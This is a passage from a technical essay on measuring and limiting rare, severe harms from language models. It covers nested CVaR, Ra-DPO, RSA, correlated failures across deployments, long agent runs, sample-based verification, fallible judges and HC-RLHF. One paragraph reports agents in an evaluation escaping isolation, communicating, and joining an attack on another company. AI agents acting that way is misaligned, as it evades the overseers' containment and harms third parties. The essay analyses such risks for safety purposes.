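and $V$ of a finished response is its cost. If $\Phi$ is the mean, $V$ of the prompt is the ordinary expected cost. If $\Phi$ is CVaR, each step looks only at the worst share of next tokens.

Suppose a response costs 10 if the model picks an unlikely first token and then an unlikely second token, each with probability 10%, and all other responses cost 0. The costly response has probability 1%, so the ordinary CVaR at $\alpha = 10\%$ is 1. The nested version applies CVaR at the second token, then at the first. After the unlikely first token, the worst 10% of continuations cost 10. After any other first token, all continuations cost 0. The worst 10% of first tokens therefore has a value of 10, so the nested risk is 10, which is the average cost of the worst 1% of responses.

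CVaR at 10% can weight any outcome at up to ten times its probability. Applying it at each of two steps can therefore weight a response at up to a hundred times its probability, so the nested risk can reach, but never exceed, the CVaR of the worst 1% of responses. Even with a tail fraction of 95% at each token, the corresponding limit for a 200-token response is the CVaR of the worst 0.0035%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, describe nested measures as more conservative than measures of the whole outcome. One would usually expect this when $\alpha$ is small, but it isn't always true. Suppose 5% of first tokens always lead to a cost of 10, and the other 95% lead to it about 5.3% of the time, so that exactly 10% of responses are costly. The ordinary CVaR at 10% is then 10, while the nested one is about 7.6.

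The nested risk also depends on how a response's probability is divided among its tokens. Suppose Model B's grave outputs follow from a single token with a probability of one in 100,000. If CVaR is taken over the worst 10% at each step, the nested risk is 1, the same as the ordinary CVaR. If the same outputs instead need five unlikely tokens in a row, each with a probability of 10%, they are equally frequent but the nested risk is 10,000. Nested risk is hard to use as a safety standard because it can differ by a factor of 10,000 for the same harm at the same frequency.

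### Ra-DPO penalises drift

Zhang and colleagues used nested risk to modify DPO in a method called Ra-DPO, presented at NeurIPS 2025. Their main concern is that training for human preferences may damage abilities the reference model already has. The loss contains a term that they call the sequential risk ratio:

$$\sum_t \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_t)}{\pi(z \mid s_t)}\right].$$

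At each position in a stored response, this measures how much less probable the new model makes the possible next tokens. If $\Phi$ is the mean, each term is a KL divergence. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new model gives them 99% and 1%. The mean of the log ratio is 0.14, but the average of its worst 10% is 2.3, because the second token has become ten times less probable.

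The term would be the same whether that token began a refusal or a set of dangerous instructions. It contains no cost score, so it controls drift from the reference model, not harm. The loss also applies $\Phi$ to one token at a time along responses already in the dataset and sums the results. A dangerous continuation that becomes possible only after an unlikely token therefore affects this term only if some stored response follows it.

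In experiments on film reviews with GPT-2 Large and assistant dialogues with Pythia-1.4B, Ra-DPO generally drifted less from the reference model than token-level DPO, an earlier method that uses the mean, and ranked preferred responses about as accurately or better. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, its second version won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for response length, compared with up to 53.0% for token-level DPO and 44.7% for ordinary DPO. The table's caption names a GPT-4 model as the opponent, but the text also names a 12-billion-parameter Pythia chat model, which seems much more plausible for models this small. None of these results measures how often the models gave harmful answers.

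### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment adds safety preferences

In December 2025, Zhang, Li and colleagues extended this approach to safety in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*. Their method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), aligns a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. It keeps these two stages from SACPO, which Wachi, Tran and colleagues introduced in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*.

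In theory, RSA places an upper limit $d$ on the nested risk of the cost, but the practical version never checks that limit. It trains the safety stage with a fixed, deliberately large multiplier, then averages the resulting model's weights with those of the helpful model. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid unstable multiplier updates, but a developer who changes the mixing ratio has no guarantee about the nested risk of the averaged model.

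RSA's loss again applies the risk measure to a ratio of token probabilities, now relative to the helpful model from the first stage. The only information about harm comes from the safety comparisons, which identify the safer response but not how much safer it is. RSA therefore trains for safety and penalises large changes in token probabilities, but it does not bound the tail of harm.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on Alpaca-7B, RSA combined helpfulness and safety better than SACPO or Safe RLHF. DeepSeek-R1 scored the responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-team prompts. RSA's harmlessness scores also varied less, which they take as evidence that it suppresses rare, severe failures. But with one response to each of 83 prompts, a failure that occurs once in 100 responses would have a 43% chance of not appearing at all.

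They also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct under injection attacks on R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions. The scores measure how well the model detects harmful cases. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag.

| Training | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| Ra-DPO with CVaR | 72.5% | 36.5% |
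| RSA with CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% |
| RSA with entropic risk | 91.0% | 30.8% |

RSA with CVaR was the only method to improve both figures over the untrained model, but the resulting model still flagged about half of the harmless cases. These scores are at best indirect evidence about the model's own worst outputs, because a model that recognises dangerous interactions may still produce them.

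## How harms add up across many deployments

The measures so far describe one output drawn at random, but a deployed model produces many. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare failures will happen. Whether a per-output limit is strict enough depends on how many outputs it covers and how their harms combine.

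### Total harm and the chance of any severe harm

Let $H_1, \dots, H_N$ be the harms of $N$ outputs from one model, each with mean $\mu$, and let $S$ be their sum. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = N\mu.$$

The expected total harm is the sum of the expected harms of the individual outputs, even when the outputs depend on one another. Models A and B both have a mean harm of 0.1 per output, so each has an expected total harm of 100,000 over a million outputs.

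The chance that at least one output does severe harm is different, because it does depend on how failures are related. If each output has probability $p$ of severe harm,

$$P(\text{at least one}) \le Np, \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N \;\text{ if outputs are independent.}$$

The bound holds however the events depend on one another, because adding the $N$ probabilities counts every overlap more than once. For Model B's grave outputs, where $p$ is one in 100,000, the two expressions compare as follows.

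| Outputs | $Np$ | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The middle column also gives the expected number of grave outputs, which is close to the probability of at least one only when that number is small. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that fails at least once in a million queries and answers a million queries a day. At exactly that rate, it would average one failure a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day is 63%, not the 100% that their approximation gives.

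They also put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models to test the effect of repeated asking. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling and 10,000 tries per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

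Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its errors also add up over 10,000 tries per question. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, since an error rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to explain all of Olmo's flags. Some of the other models' flags may still be mistakes.

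The chance of failure also varies between queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the chance of at least one failure as $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability for query $i$, and notes that a few queries often carry much of the risk. Suppose 10,000 queries have an average failure probability of one in 100,000. If all of them are equally risky, the chance of any failure is 9.5%. If one query fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, the chance is 10%. But if a hundred users copy that risky query, at least one failure is almost certain.

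### From a limit on the deployment to a limit per output

A developer who knows the limit on harm for a whole deployment can use it to calculate a limit for each output. Every per-output limit in the table is strict enough to keep the deployment within its overall limit, however the outputs depend on each other.

| Limit on the deployment | Per-output limit |
|---|---|
| Expected total harm at most $T$ | $\mathbb{E}[H] \le T/N$ |
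| Chance of any output above $\tau$ at most $\delta$ | $P(H > \tau) \le \delta/N$ |
| Average total in the worst share $\alpha$ of deployments at most $T$ | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H) \le T/N$ |
| Total never above $T$ | $H \le T/N$ for every output |

Only the conversion for expected total harm is exact. The others can be much stricter than necessary. For example, a per-output limit can be no higher than 1 unit of harm if it must guarantee a total of at most a million units over a million outputs. This limit rules out Model A, even though A's total would almost certainly be close to 100,000 units if its failures were independent.

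A limit on the chance of any severe output becomes stricter for each output as the number of outputs grows. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of any severe output among a billion, each output's probability of being severe must be at most one in 100 billion. Assuming independence would raise this per-output limit by only half a percent. None of the fine-tuning experiments described above set a tail fraction below 1%, which is a billion times larger than the per-output limit.

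### The case for limiting the mean

Scale also provides the best argument for the expected-cost constraint. If the harms from $N$ outputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the total harm has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. The expected total grows in proportion to $N$, so the spread becomes small relative to the expected total as $N$ increases.

| Outputs | Expected total, both models | Standard deviation, Model A | Standard deviation, Model B |
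|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 31,000 | 1 million |

Over 10,000 outputs, A produces about 100 wasted afternoons, while B most likely does no harm, but if it does any, it does at least 10,000 units. Over a billion outputs, the standard deviation of B's total harm is only 1% of the expected total, so both models will do very nearly 100 million units of harm.

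This doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distribution. For independent outputs and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$P\big(S/N > \mu + \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

*Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher, 2024) uses a bound of this kind for a bank with many borrowers. If Model B produces a billion outputs, the bound implies at most a 1% chance that total harm is more than 10% above its expected value, and the real chance is far smaller.

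If the severity scale is right, outputs are independent and harms add up, a limit on the mean controls the total harm that actually occurs. A tail limit then reduces helpfulness without further reducing total harm. Suppose a model has both A's minor failures and B's grave ones, for a mean harm of 0.2, and the developer has to halve it. Removing the minor failures lowers average reward by 1 point. Removing the grave ones lowers it by 3 points, because the model has to refuse most chemistry questions. A mean limit allows either option, but a strict tail limit requires the second. Total harm over a billion outputs is about 100 million either way, but the tail limit leaves users with 2 points less reward.

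Someone who cares only about the expected total doesn't need to assume independence. But the argument always depends on measuring severity on the right scale, and cost scores don't provide one. On the made-up but plausible scores in the first section, B looked 375 times safer than A even though their mean harm was the same. The argument therefore supports limiting mean harm, but gives little support to limiting the mean of a score learned from human comparisons.

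### One fault shared by every output

A third model, Model C, has a one in 100,000 chance of a single fault that makes every one of its outputs do 10,000 units of harm. Otherwise, none of its outputs does any harm.

A single output from C has the same harm distribution as one from B, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing 10,000 units of harm. The two models therefore have the same mean, maximum and CVaR at every $\alpha$, and the same result on every chance constraint. Stochastic dominance can't distinguish them either, since it compares only these distributions. The table shows what happens over a million outputs, assuming A and B each produce independent outputs.

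| Over a million outputs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total harm | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 1,000 | 32,000 | 32 million |
| Chance of any harm | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.001% |
| Average total in the worst 1% of deployments | 103,000 | 193,000 | 10 million |
| Total in the worst possible case | 10 million | 10 billion | 10 billion |

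The chance of any harm is a misleading measure here. A developer who limited only this chance would strongly prefer C to B, because C's failures all happen together and so harm occurs far less often. But when C fails, it does 10 billion units of harm, while B rarely does more than 200,000.

It is hard to see how a model like C could arise in the set-up from the first section, because outputs are independent if each comes from a fresh draw of a prompt and a response and the policy stays fixed. The dependence between C's outputs has to come from something they share. Someone may publish a jailbreak that thousands of people copy on the same day, or a developer may add a faulty instruction to every conversation. Training may also have left a flaw in the weights that stays hidden until some condition affects all copies at once. C's one in 100,000 is the probability of that shared event, and sampling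 from the model under normal conditions reveals almost nothing about it.

Much weaker dependence is enough to undo the averaging. If every pair of outputs has a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = N\sigma^2\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big).$$

With $\rho = 0.001$, Model A's standard deviation over a million outputs rises from 1,000 to about 31,500, roughly the same as Model B's without correlation. Relative to the expected total, this is no smaller than it would be for 1,000 independent outputs. Adding more outputs hardly reduces this ratio, because it never falls below about 31%.

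Even a known limit on correlation says little about the worst cases. De Vecchi and colleagues prove that losses with an arbitrarily small positive dependence can look independent up to some threshold and move in perfect step beyond it. Their example has 1,000 borrowers who each default with a probability of 1%, which happens to be Model A's failure rate. It works as follows:

1. In 99.9% of years, borrowers default independently, each with a probability of about 0.9%. There are then about nine defaults a year and rarely more than 20.
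2. In the remaining 0.1% of years, every borrower defaults.
3. Each borrower's overall default probability is still 1%, and the correlation between any two borrowers is just under 0.1.

The value at risk (VaR) at the 99.9% level is 1,000 defaults, compared with 20 for ordinary years alone. This factor of 50 depends on the crisis having a probability of at least 0.1%, because VaR excludes anything rarer than its cut-off. The wider problem remains even if the crisis is rarer than that. A bank with a few decades of records will probably have seen only ordinary years, so defaults will look independent in its data. A developer with a few months of usage logs is in much the same position.

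### Tail limits on the total

CVaR helps here because it is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed this as one of four properties that any sensible risk measure should have. The others are that a position which never loses money carries no positive risk, that doubling a position doubles its risk, and that adding a fixed amount of cash to a position lowers its risk by that amount.

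Artzner and colleagues' own tail measure, the expected loss given that the loss reaches VaR, isn't always subadditive when single loss values have positive probability. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) shows that CVaR has all four properties for any distribution with a finite expected loss, and credits the proof of subadditivity to an earlier paper. Analyzing harm from language models requires this more general result because the harm is usually zero, so a single value has positive probability.

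The earlier description of CVaR as a worst-case reweighting gives a short proof. For the sum of two outputs, a single set of weights has to serve both. Choosing the weights separately for each output can only give a higher figure, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H_1 + H_2) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H_1) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H_2).$$

The CVaR of the total for $N$ outputs from the same model is therefore at most $N$ times the CVaR of one output. At $\alpha = 1\%$, all three models have a per-output CVaR of 10, so the bound for a million outputs is 10 million. Model C reaches this bound, while A and B stay far below it.

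The bound can't be improved without knowing more about how the losses depend on each other. *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (2021) shows that, for two losses, the worst case is no lower even if we know that one never exceeds the other. De Vecchi and colleagues find that knowing the dependence is small doesn't lower the worst case either, for any number of identically distributed losses, if $\alpha$ is small enough.

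Value at risk (VaR), and with it the chance constraint, gives no such protection. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, each of Model B's outputs has a VaR of zero, so the VaRs of 10,000 outputs sum to zero. Yet the total harm from 10,000 independent outputs has a VaR of 20,000, because the chance of two or more grave outputs is about 0.5%. Daníelsson and co-authors report that banks and their regulators still clearly prefer VaR, mainly because it needs less data and is easier to check against past results (first version 2005, titled *Sub-additivity re-examined*).

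A developer could also apply CVaR to the total instead of to each output. At $\alpha = 1\%$, this clearly separates the three models, as the row for the worst 1% of deployments shows, even though their per-output CVaRs are identical. But each deployment provides only one observation of the total, so to estimate its tail, the developer has to describe possible shared faults and assign them probabilities, which relies much more on judgement than on sampling.

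### Evidence that models fail together

Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, gives some idea of how common shared failures are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies two firms that can use the same algorithm to choose whom to hire. It shows that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even without a sudden shock that hits everyone at once, which had been the main worry until then.

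The harm depends on what the systems share. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether systems with common components tend to fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the adaptation method.

The largest comparison of language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

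| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did models with the same architecture on HuggingFace, where that information was available. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, switching to a better model from a different supplier will provide less independence than it seems to.

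These figures don't translate directly into correlated harm. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than they would by guessing at random. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they go wrong on the same question. Exam mistakes also may not resemble dangerous outputs.

Copies of a single model share all their weights, so they probably have more in common than any of these pairs, but they don't necessarily fail at the same moment. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, thousands of samples from the same weights refused a question before one complied. Random sampling scatters this kind of failure across users, as in Model B. Model C becomes a realistic worry when the copies also share whatever triggers the failure.

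Copies can also influence one another, which makes their behaviour statistically dependent. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated during an evaluation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. A per-output measure computed from agents running alone would miss behaviour that starts only when they communicate.

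One response is to constrain joint failures directly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) aims to control how often individually accurate predictors are wrong together. A language-model version could limit the probability that many copies exceed $\tau$ in the same hour. Model B would easily pass such a limit. Model C would fail a limit below one in 100,000 if the developer had managed to include the shared fault in the estimate.

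### Harms that do not simply add up

The case for the mean also depends on twice as much harm being twice as bad. Damage might instead grow with the square of total harm, because hospitals, police or banks can cope with a small amount of harm but not a large amount. If a total harm of 100,000 causes 100,000 units of damage, the expected damage over a million outputs is about 100,010 for Model A, 110,000 for Model B and 10 billion for Model C.

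The gap between A and B is only 10%, and it almost disappears over a billion outputs. This kind of damage is therefore a weak argument against using the mean when failures are independent, but a strong one when they are correlated.

Damage may also grow faster than expected within a single event, so one grave output may be worse than a thousand wasted afternoons that add up to the same 10,000 units. A defender of the mean can fairly reply that the severity scale is then wrong and B's outputs should count for more. But that defense depends entirely on severity scores that nobody knows how to measure precisely.

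Irreversible harm is harder to fit into an average. Suppose one in a thousand of Model B's grave outputs causes a loss society can't recover from. Each output then has a one in 100 million chance of causing it. Over a million outputs, the chance of permanent loss is 1%, and over a billion it is 99.995%. Long-run averages assume that good outcomes can eventually offset bad ones, which may not be possible after such a loss. The developer has to limit the chance of the loss ever happening, so $N$ should cover every output the technology will produce. To keep that chance to 1% at a billion outputs a day for ten years, each output's chance of causing the loss can be no more than about three in a thousand trillion.

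With other harms, later failures do less damage than the first. Once a model has given someone working instructions for making a dangerous chemical, a second copy may make little difference. Jones and colleagues ask whether any query in a deployment produces such instructions, because a single failure can be catastrophic. That measure counts only the first failure, so it suits a secret that can leak only once but would understate the harm of fraud against a million separate victims.

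The same total harm can also fall on many people or on a few. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms used language models to rank applicants and each firm interviewed its top quarter, so applicants received five interviews on average. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

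Not all of that gap comes from shared mistakes. The firms were filling the same job, so good rankings should agree to some extent, and some firms ended up with the same model. The simulation still shows how little we can learn about individuals from an average. Applicants averaged 15 rejections in both cases, but rejection by every employer is probably much worse than rejection by most of them.

Model A's failures could also be concentrated on a few users. Suppose it answers 1% of prompts badly and everyone sends it 1,000 prompts. If the failures are spread evenly, each person gets about ten bad answers. If they all fall on the 1% of users who write in a language the model handles badly, those users get only bad answers. Every per-output measure is the same in both cases. To catch the second case, a developer has to add up the harm to each user and apply a limit to those totals.

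### What each constraint assumes

Each constraint assumes something about which harms count and how they combine. The table states them for true harm, with limits that apply to each of $N$ outputs.

| Constraint | Assumption about harms | Guarantee for $N$ outputs | What it can still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: $\mathbb{E}[H] \le d$ | Units of harm are interchangeable and add up, whoever suffers them | Expected total at most $Nd$ | Rare disasters, if minor harm is low enough |
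| Chance: $P(H > \tau) \le \alpha$ | Violations are countable and equally bad, and harm up to $\tau$ doesn't matter | Expected number of violations at most $N\alpha$ | Violations of any severity, and any amount of harm below $\tau$ |
| CVaR: $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H) \le d$ | Harm adds up within the worst share $\alpha$ | Average total in the worst share $\alpha$ of deployments at most $Nd$ | Very severe harm that is rare within the tail |
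| Per-output: $H \le d$ | Nothing can offset harm above $d$, and harm up to $d$ doesn't matter | Total at most $Nd$ in every case | Harm just below $d$ on every output |

The guarantees hold under any dependence between outputs, so they also cover Model C, but only because they are loose. A mean limit of 0.1 keeps C's expected total over a million outputs at 100,000, but doesn't prevent the one case in 100,000 in which the total is 10 billion. Of the four limits, only a per-output limit caps the total in that case, but to keep it below a million, the limit would have to prohibit nearly every output that does any noticeable harm.

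A developer could reasonably combine several of these limits. A mean limit suits wasted afternoons, which are numerous, reversible and close to additive. A strict limit on probability makes more sense for help with weapons, and $N$ should be the number of outputs over the model's whole lifetime. Shared faults need a separate limit on joint failures, because no per-output limit can distinguish them from independent faults.

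### Long agent runs

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and reading the results. Risk adds up across these steps as it does across outputs. If each step has a one in 100,000 chance of causing severe harm, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance of doing so. If a developer keeps the same per-step limit while runs grow from ten steps to 1,000, the limit allows about 100 times as much risk per task.

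Steps within an agent's run are rarely independent, because each one builds on what came before. Suppose two agents take 1,000 steps per run, and both average one bad step per run. The first misbehaves at random on one step in 1,000, so about 63% of its runs contain at least one bad step. The second goes wrong at the start of one run in 1,000 and keeps misbehaving until the end. The second agent is probably more dangerous, since a thousand consecutive attempts to break into a server can succeed where scattered attempts would not. The assumption that harms add up is therefore even harder to defend for agents than for separate answers.

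A long run gives people time to intervene. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) explain in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* that risk over several periods differs from one-period risk partly because new information arrives along the way, so it may be necessary to account for monitoring between periods. Suppose an agent goes wrong after step 200 of 1,000 and does 10 units of harm on every later step. Without supervision, the total harm is 8,000 units. If someone checks every 50 steps and stops the run at the first sign of trouble, the total is 500. Each bad step does the same harm in both cases, so a limit on harm per step would not distinguish between them.

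## Estimating rare harms and verifying that a constraint holds

A limit on harm is only useful if the developer can check whether the model meets it. Sampling outputs and counting the harmful ones works well for frequent failures like Model A's, but failures as rare as Model B's usually don't appear in the sample.

### How many clean samples a limit requires

Suppose each output has probability $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others. A sample of $n$ outputs then contains no harmful ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

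$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ outputs contain no failures, the developer can rule out failure rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures.

| Clean samples | Failure rate ruled out | Chance that Model A passes | Chance that Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 1 in 33 | 37% | 99.9% |
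| 1,000 | above 1 in 330 | 0.004% | 99% |
| 10,000 | above 1 in 3,300 | almost zero | 90% |
| 300,000 | above 1 in 100,000 | almost zero | 5% |

A model with a true failure rate of one in a million meets a limit of one in 100,000, but it has a 26% chance of failing a test that allows no failures in 300,000 samples. A test that allows one failure needs about 474,000 samples to give the same confidence that the limit holds.

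Limits on severe harm across a whole deployment are much harder to verify. If the deployment will produce $N$ outputs, a per-output limit of $0.01/N$ keeps the chance of any severe output to 1%. To confirm that limit, the developer would have to test about $300N$ outputs and find no severe ones.

Each sample also has to be an independent draw of both the prompt and the response. Suppose Model B's grave outputs all come from one prompt in 100,000. A test with 300 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has 300,000 samples, but it has a 99% chance of missing that prompt.

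A sample with no harmful outputs limits how often harm can plausibly occur, but not how severe it can be. A chance constraint is therefore the easiest tail limit to verify, and 300 harmless outputs are enough when $\alpha$ is 1%. For the mean and CVaR, the developer also needs an upper limit on harm. If no output can do more than 10,000 units of harm, 1,000 harmless outputs are still compatible with a mean harm of 30 and a CVaR of 10,000 at $\alpha = 0.1\%$, because up to 0.3% of outputs could do the maximum harm. Sampling can never confirm a per-output limit, though a single violation disproves it.

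Training on sampled violations has the same problem. Liu and colleagues show that the error in their estimated CVaR gradients shrinks as each batch includes more prompts and more responses. The noise also depends on $\alpha$. At the correct threshold, each response's contribution to the threshold update has a variance of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. This is 9 at $\alpha = 10\%$ and about 100,000 at $\alpha = 0.001\%$, so the batch must be about 11,000 times larger at the smaller $\alpha$ to give an equally accurate update.

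### Judges that make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful output. Suppose an automated judge catches every grave output but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Over a million outputs from Model B, it flags about 1,000 harmless outputs and 10 grave ones. This total of about 1,010 doesn't show that B is dangerous, because a harmless model would typically get 1,000 flags, give or take about 32.

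People can review the 1,010 flagged outputs, which is far less work than reading a million. But they also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add about 10 false cases to the 10 real ones, and the estimated failure rate doubles.

Missed cases are worse because they make the model look safer than it is. If the judge catches only half of the grave outputs, 300,000 samples without a flag rule out rates above one in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000. The developer can measure the catch rate only on known examples of grave harm, and the judge may do much worse on kinds of harm that those examples don't include.

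The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents by multiplying a model's measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation for different definitions of failure. A definition that covers twice as many outputs doubles the forecast. That comparison used 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts. Even if all 9,000 outputs were independent and none failed, they would not rule out about 330,000 incidents per billion queries.

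### Why cost scores are least reliable at the extreme

A cost score is little help in measuring severity, because it reflects how reliably people agree on which output is worse, and they almost always agree about the worst outputs.

Suppose people compare a grave output with a mildly bad one 100 times and always choose the grave one as more harmful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this result has a probability of 51% if the gap between the two harm scores is 5, 97% if it is 8, and almost exactly 100% if it is 3,000. The comparisons therefore can't be used to tell whether the gap should be 8 or 3,000. The grave output's score depends on when training stops and how the network extrapolates from milder examples.

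Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that even scores from a dedicated toxicity classifier are hard to interpret. A sentence that scores 0.85 might be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in a historical study.

Training against the cost model makes its errors matter more, because training favours responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 possible responses to a prompt are equally harmful, and the cost model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The response with the lowest score will look, on average, about 3.2 points safer than it is. The errors are probably larger for severely harmful outputs, since the cost model's training data contains few of them.

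Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this bias if the same cost model scores the responses. The policy has learned to produce the kinds of responses whose cost the model underestimates, and it will produce them on the new prompts too. A fair test needs human ratings of the policy's responses, or at least ratings from a judge that wasn't used in training.

### HC-RLHF and its confidence bound

If we accept the cost score as it is, verifying a limit on its mean takes far fewer samples than verifying a limit on rare failures. High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the June 2025 method from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds such a test to Safe RLHF:

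1. The algorithm divides the available prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It fine-tunes a candidate model on the training prompts. The limit applies to the mean cost plus $K$ standard deviations, so the candidate has to stay some distance below the real limit.
3. The candidate answers the $m$ test prompts, and the cost model scores the responses.
4. The algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost. It returns the candidate if the bound meets the limit $d$, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

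The confidence bound comes from Student's t-test:

$$\bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \;\le\; d,$$

where $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 8 and $\delta = 10\%$, the measured mean has to be only 0.16 points below the limit.

The margin in step 2 is much larger. With the paper's settings and training batches of 128, $K$ would be about 0.5, which puts the target 4 points below the limit. Training goes through many versions of the model, and one may seem safe on the training prompts by luck. The extra margin therefore makes the final candidate more likely to pass.

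The standard deviation in step 2 also changes what the model learns, because it penalises costs that are far from the mean in either direction. If the mean is −5, a response with a cost of −15 adds as much to this part of the penalty as one with a cost of 5. This weakens the incentive to offset unsafe responses with extremely safe ones.

The paper proves that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. This bound covers errors about the average and doesn't measure how often outputs are harmful. Suppose half of a model's responses have a cost of 5 and the other half have a cost of −6. The mean is −0.5, so with 4,000 test prompts the model would almost certainly pass a safety test with a limit of zero, even though half of its responses are unsafe.

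The proof also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for ordinary cost scores but a very bad one for rare, severe harm. Suppose the developer could measure true harm and set a limit of 0.05 on its mean. Model B has a mean of 0.1, so it violates the limit. But 96% of samples of 4,000 outputs from model B contain no grave output, and in those samples the measured mean and standard deviation are both zero, so B passes. The test is therefore wrong 96% of the time, although the proof puts its error rate at 10% at most.

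Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative, avoids the normal approximation but requires a known range of scores. If harm runs from 0 to 10,000, the margin for 4,000 samples is about 170, and even a perfectly harmless model would fail. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take 46 billion samples. Counting clean samples requires far fewer here, since 460,000 clean outputs would be enough to show at 90% confidence that the mean is below 0.05.

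HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point of its cost scale. The test can still verify that the mean score is below zero, but it is unclear what level of harm that corresponds to.

In the main test of the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 prompts, a limit of zero and $\delta = 10\%$. It never returned a model that violated the limit. By the calculation above, 30 trials without a violation rule out failure rates above about 9.5%, which is barely enough to support the 10% guarantee. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

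A second experiment with Llama3.2-3B used stricter limits, with one run per limit. HC-RLHF met all of them, down to −12, while Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but violated −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods on 100 new prompts, judging the HC-RLHF response less harmful on 46 and the Safe RLHF response less harmful on 29. This suggests that the larger safety margin in training improved the responses enough for a separate judge to notice, although the sample is small.

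### Calibrating a cutoff for the tail

Chen and colleagues test the tail instead of the mean, and use human ratings instead of the score from a cost model. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and puts a filter after it. An automated judge scores each response, and only responses that score below a cutoff can reach the user. The developer chooses the cutoff as follows:

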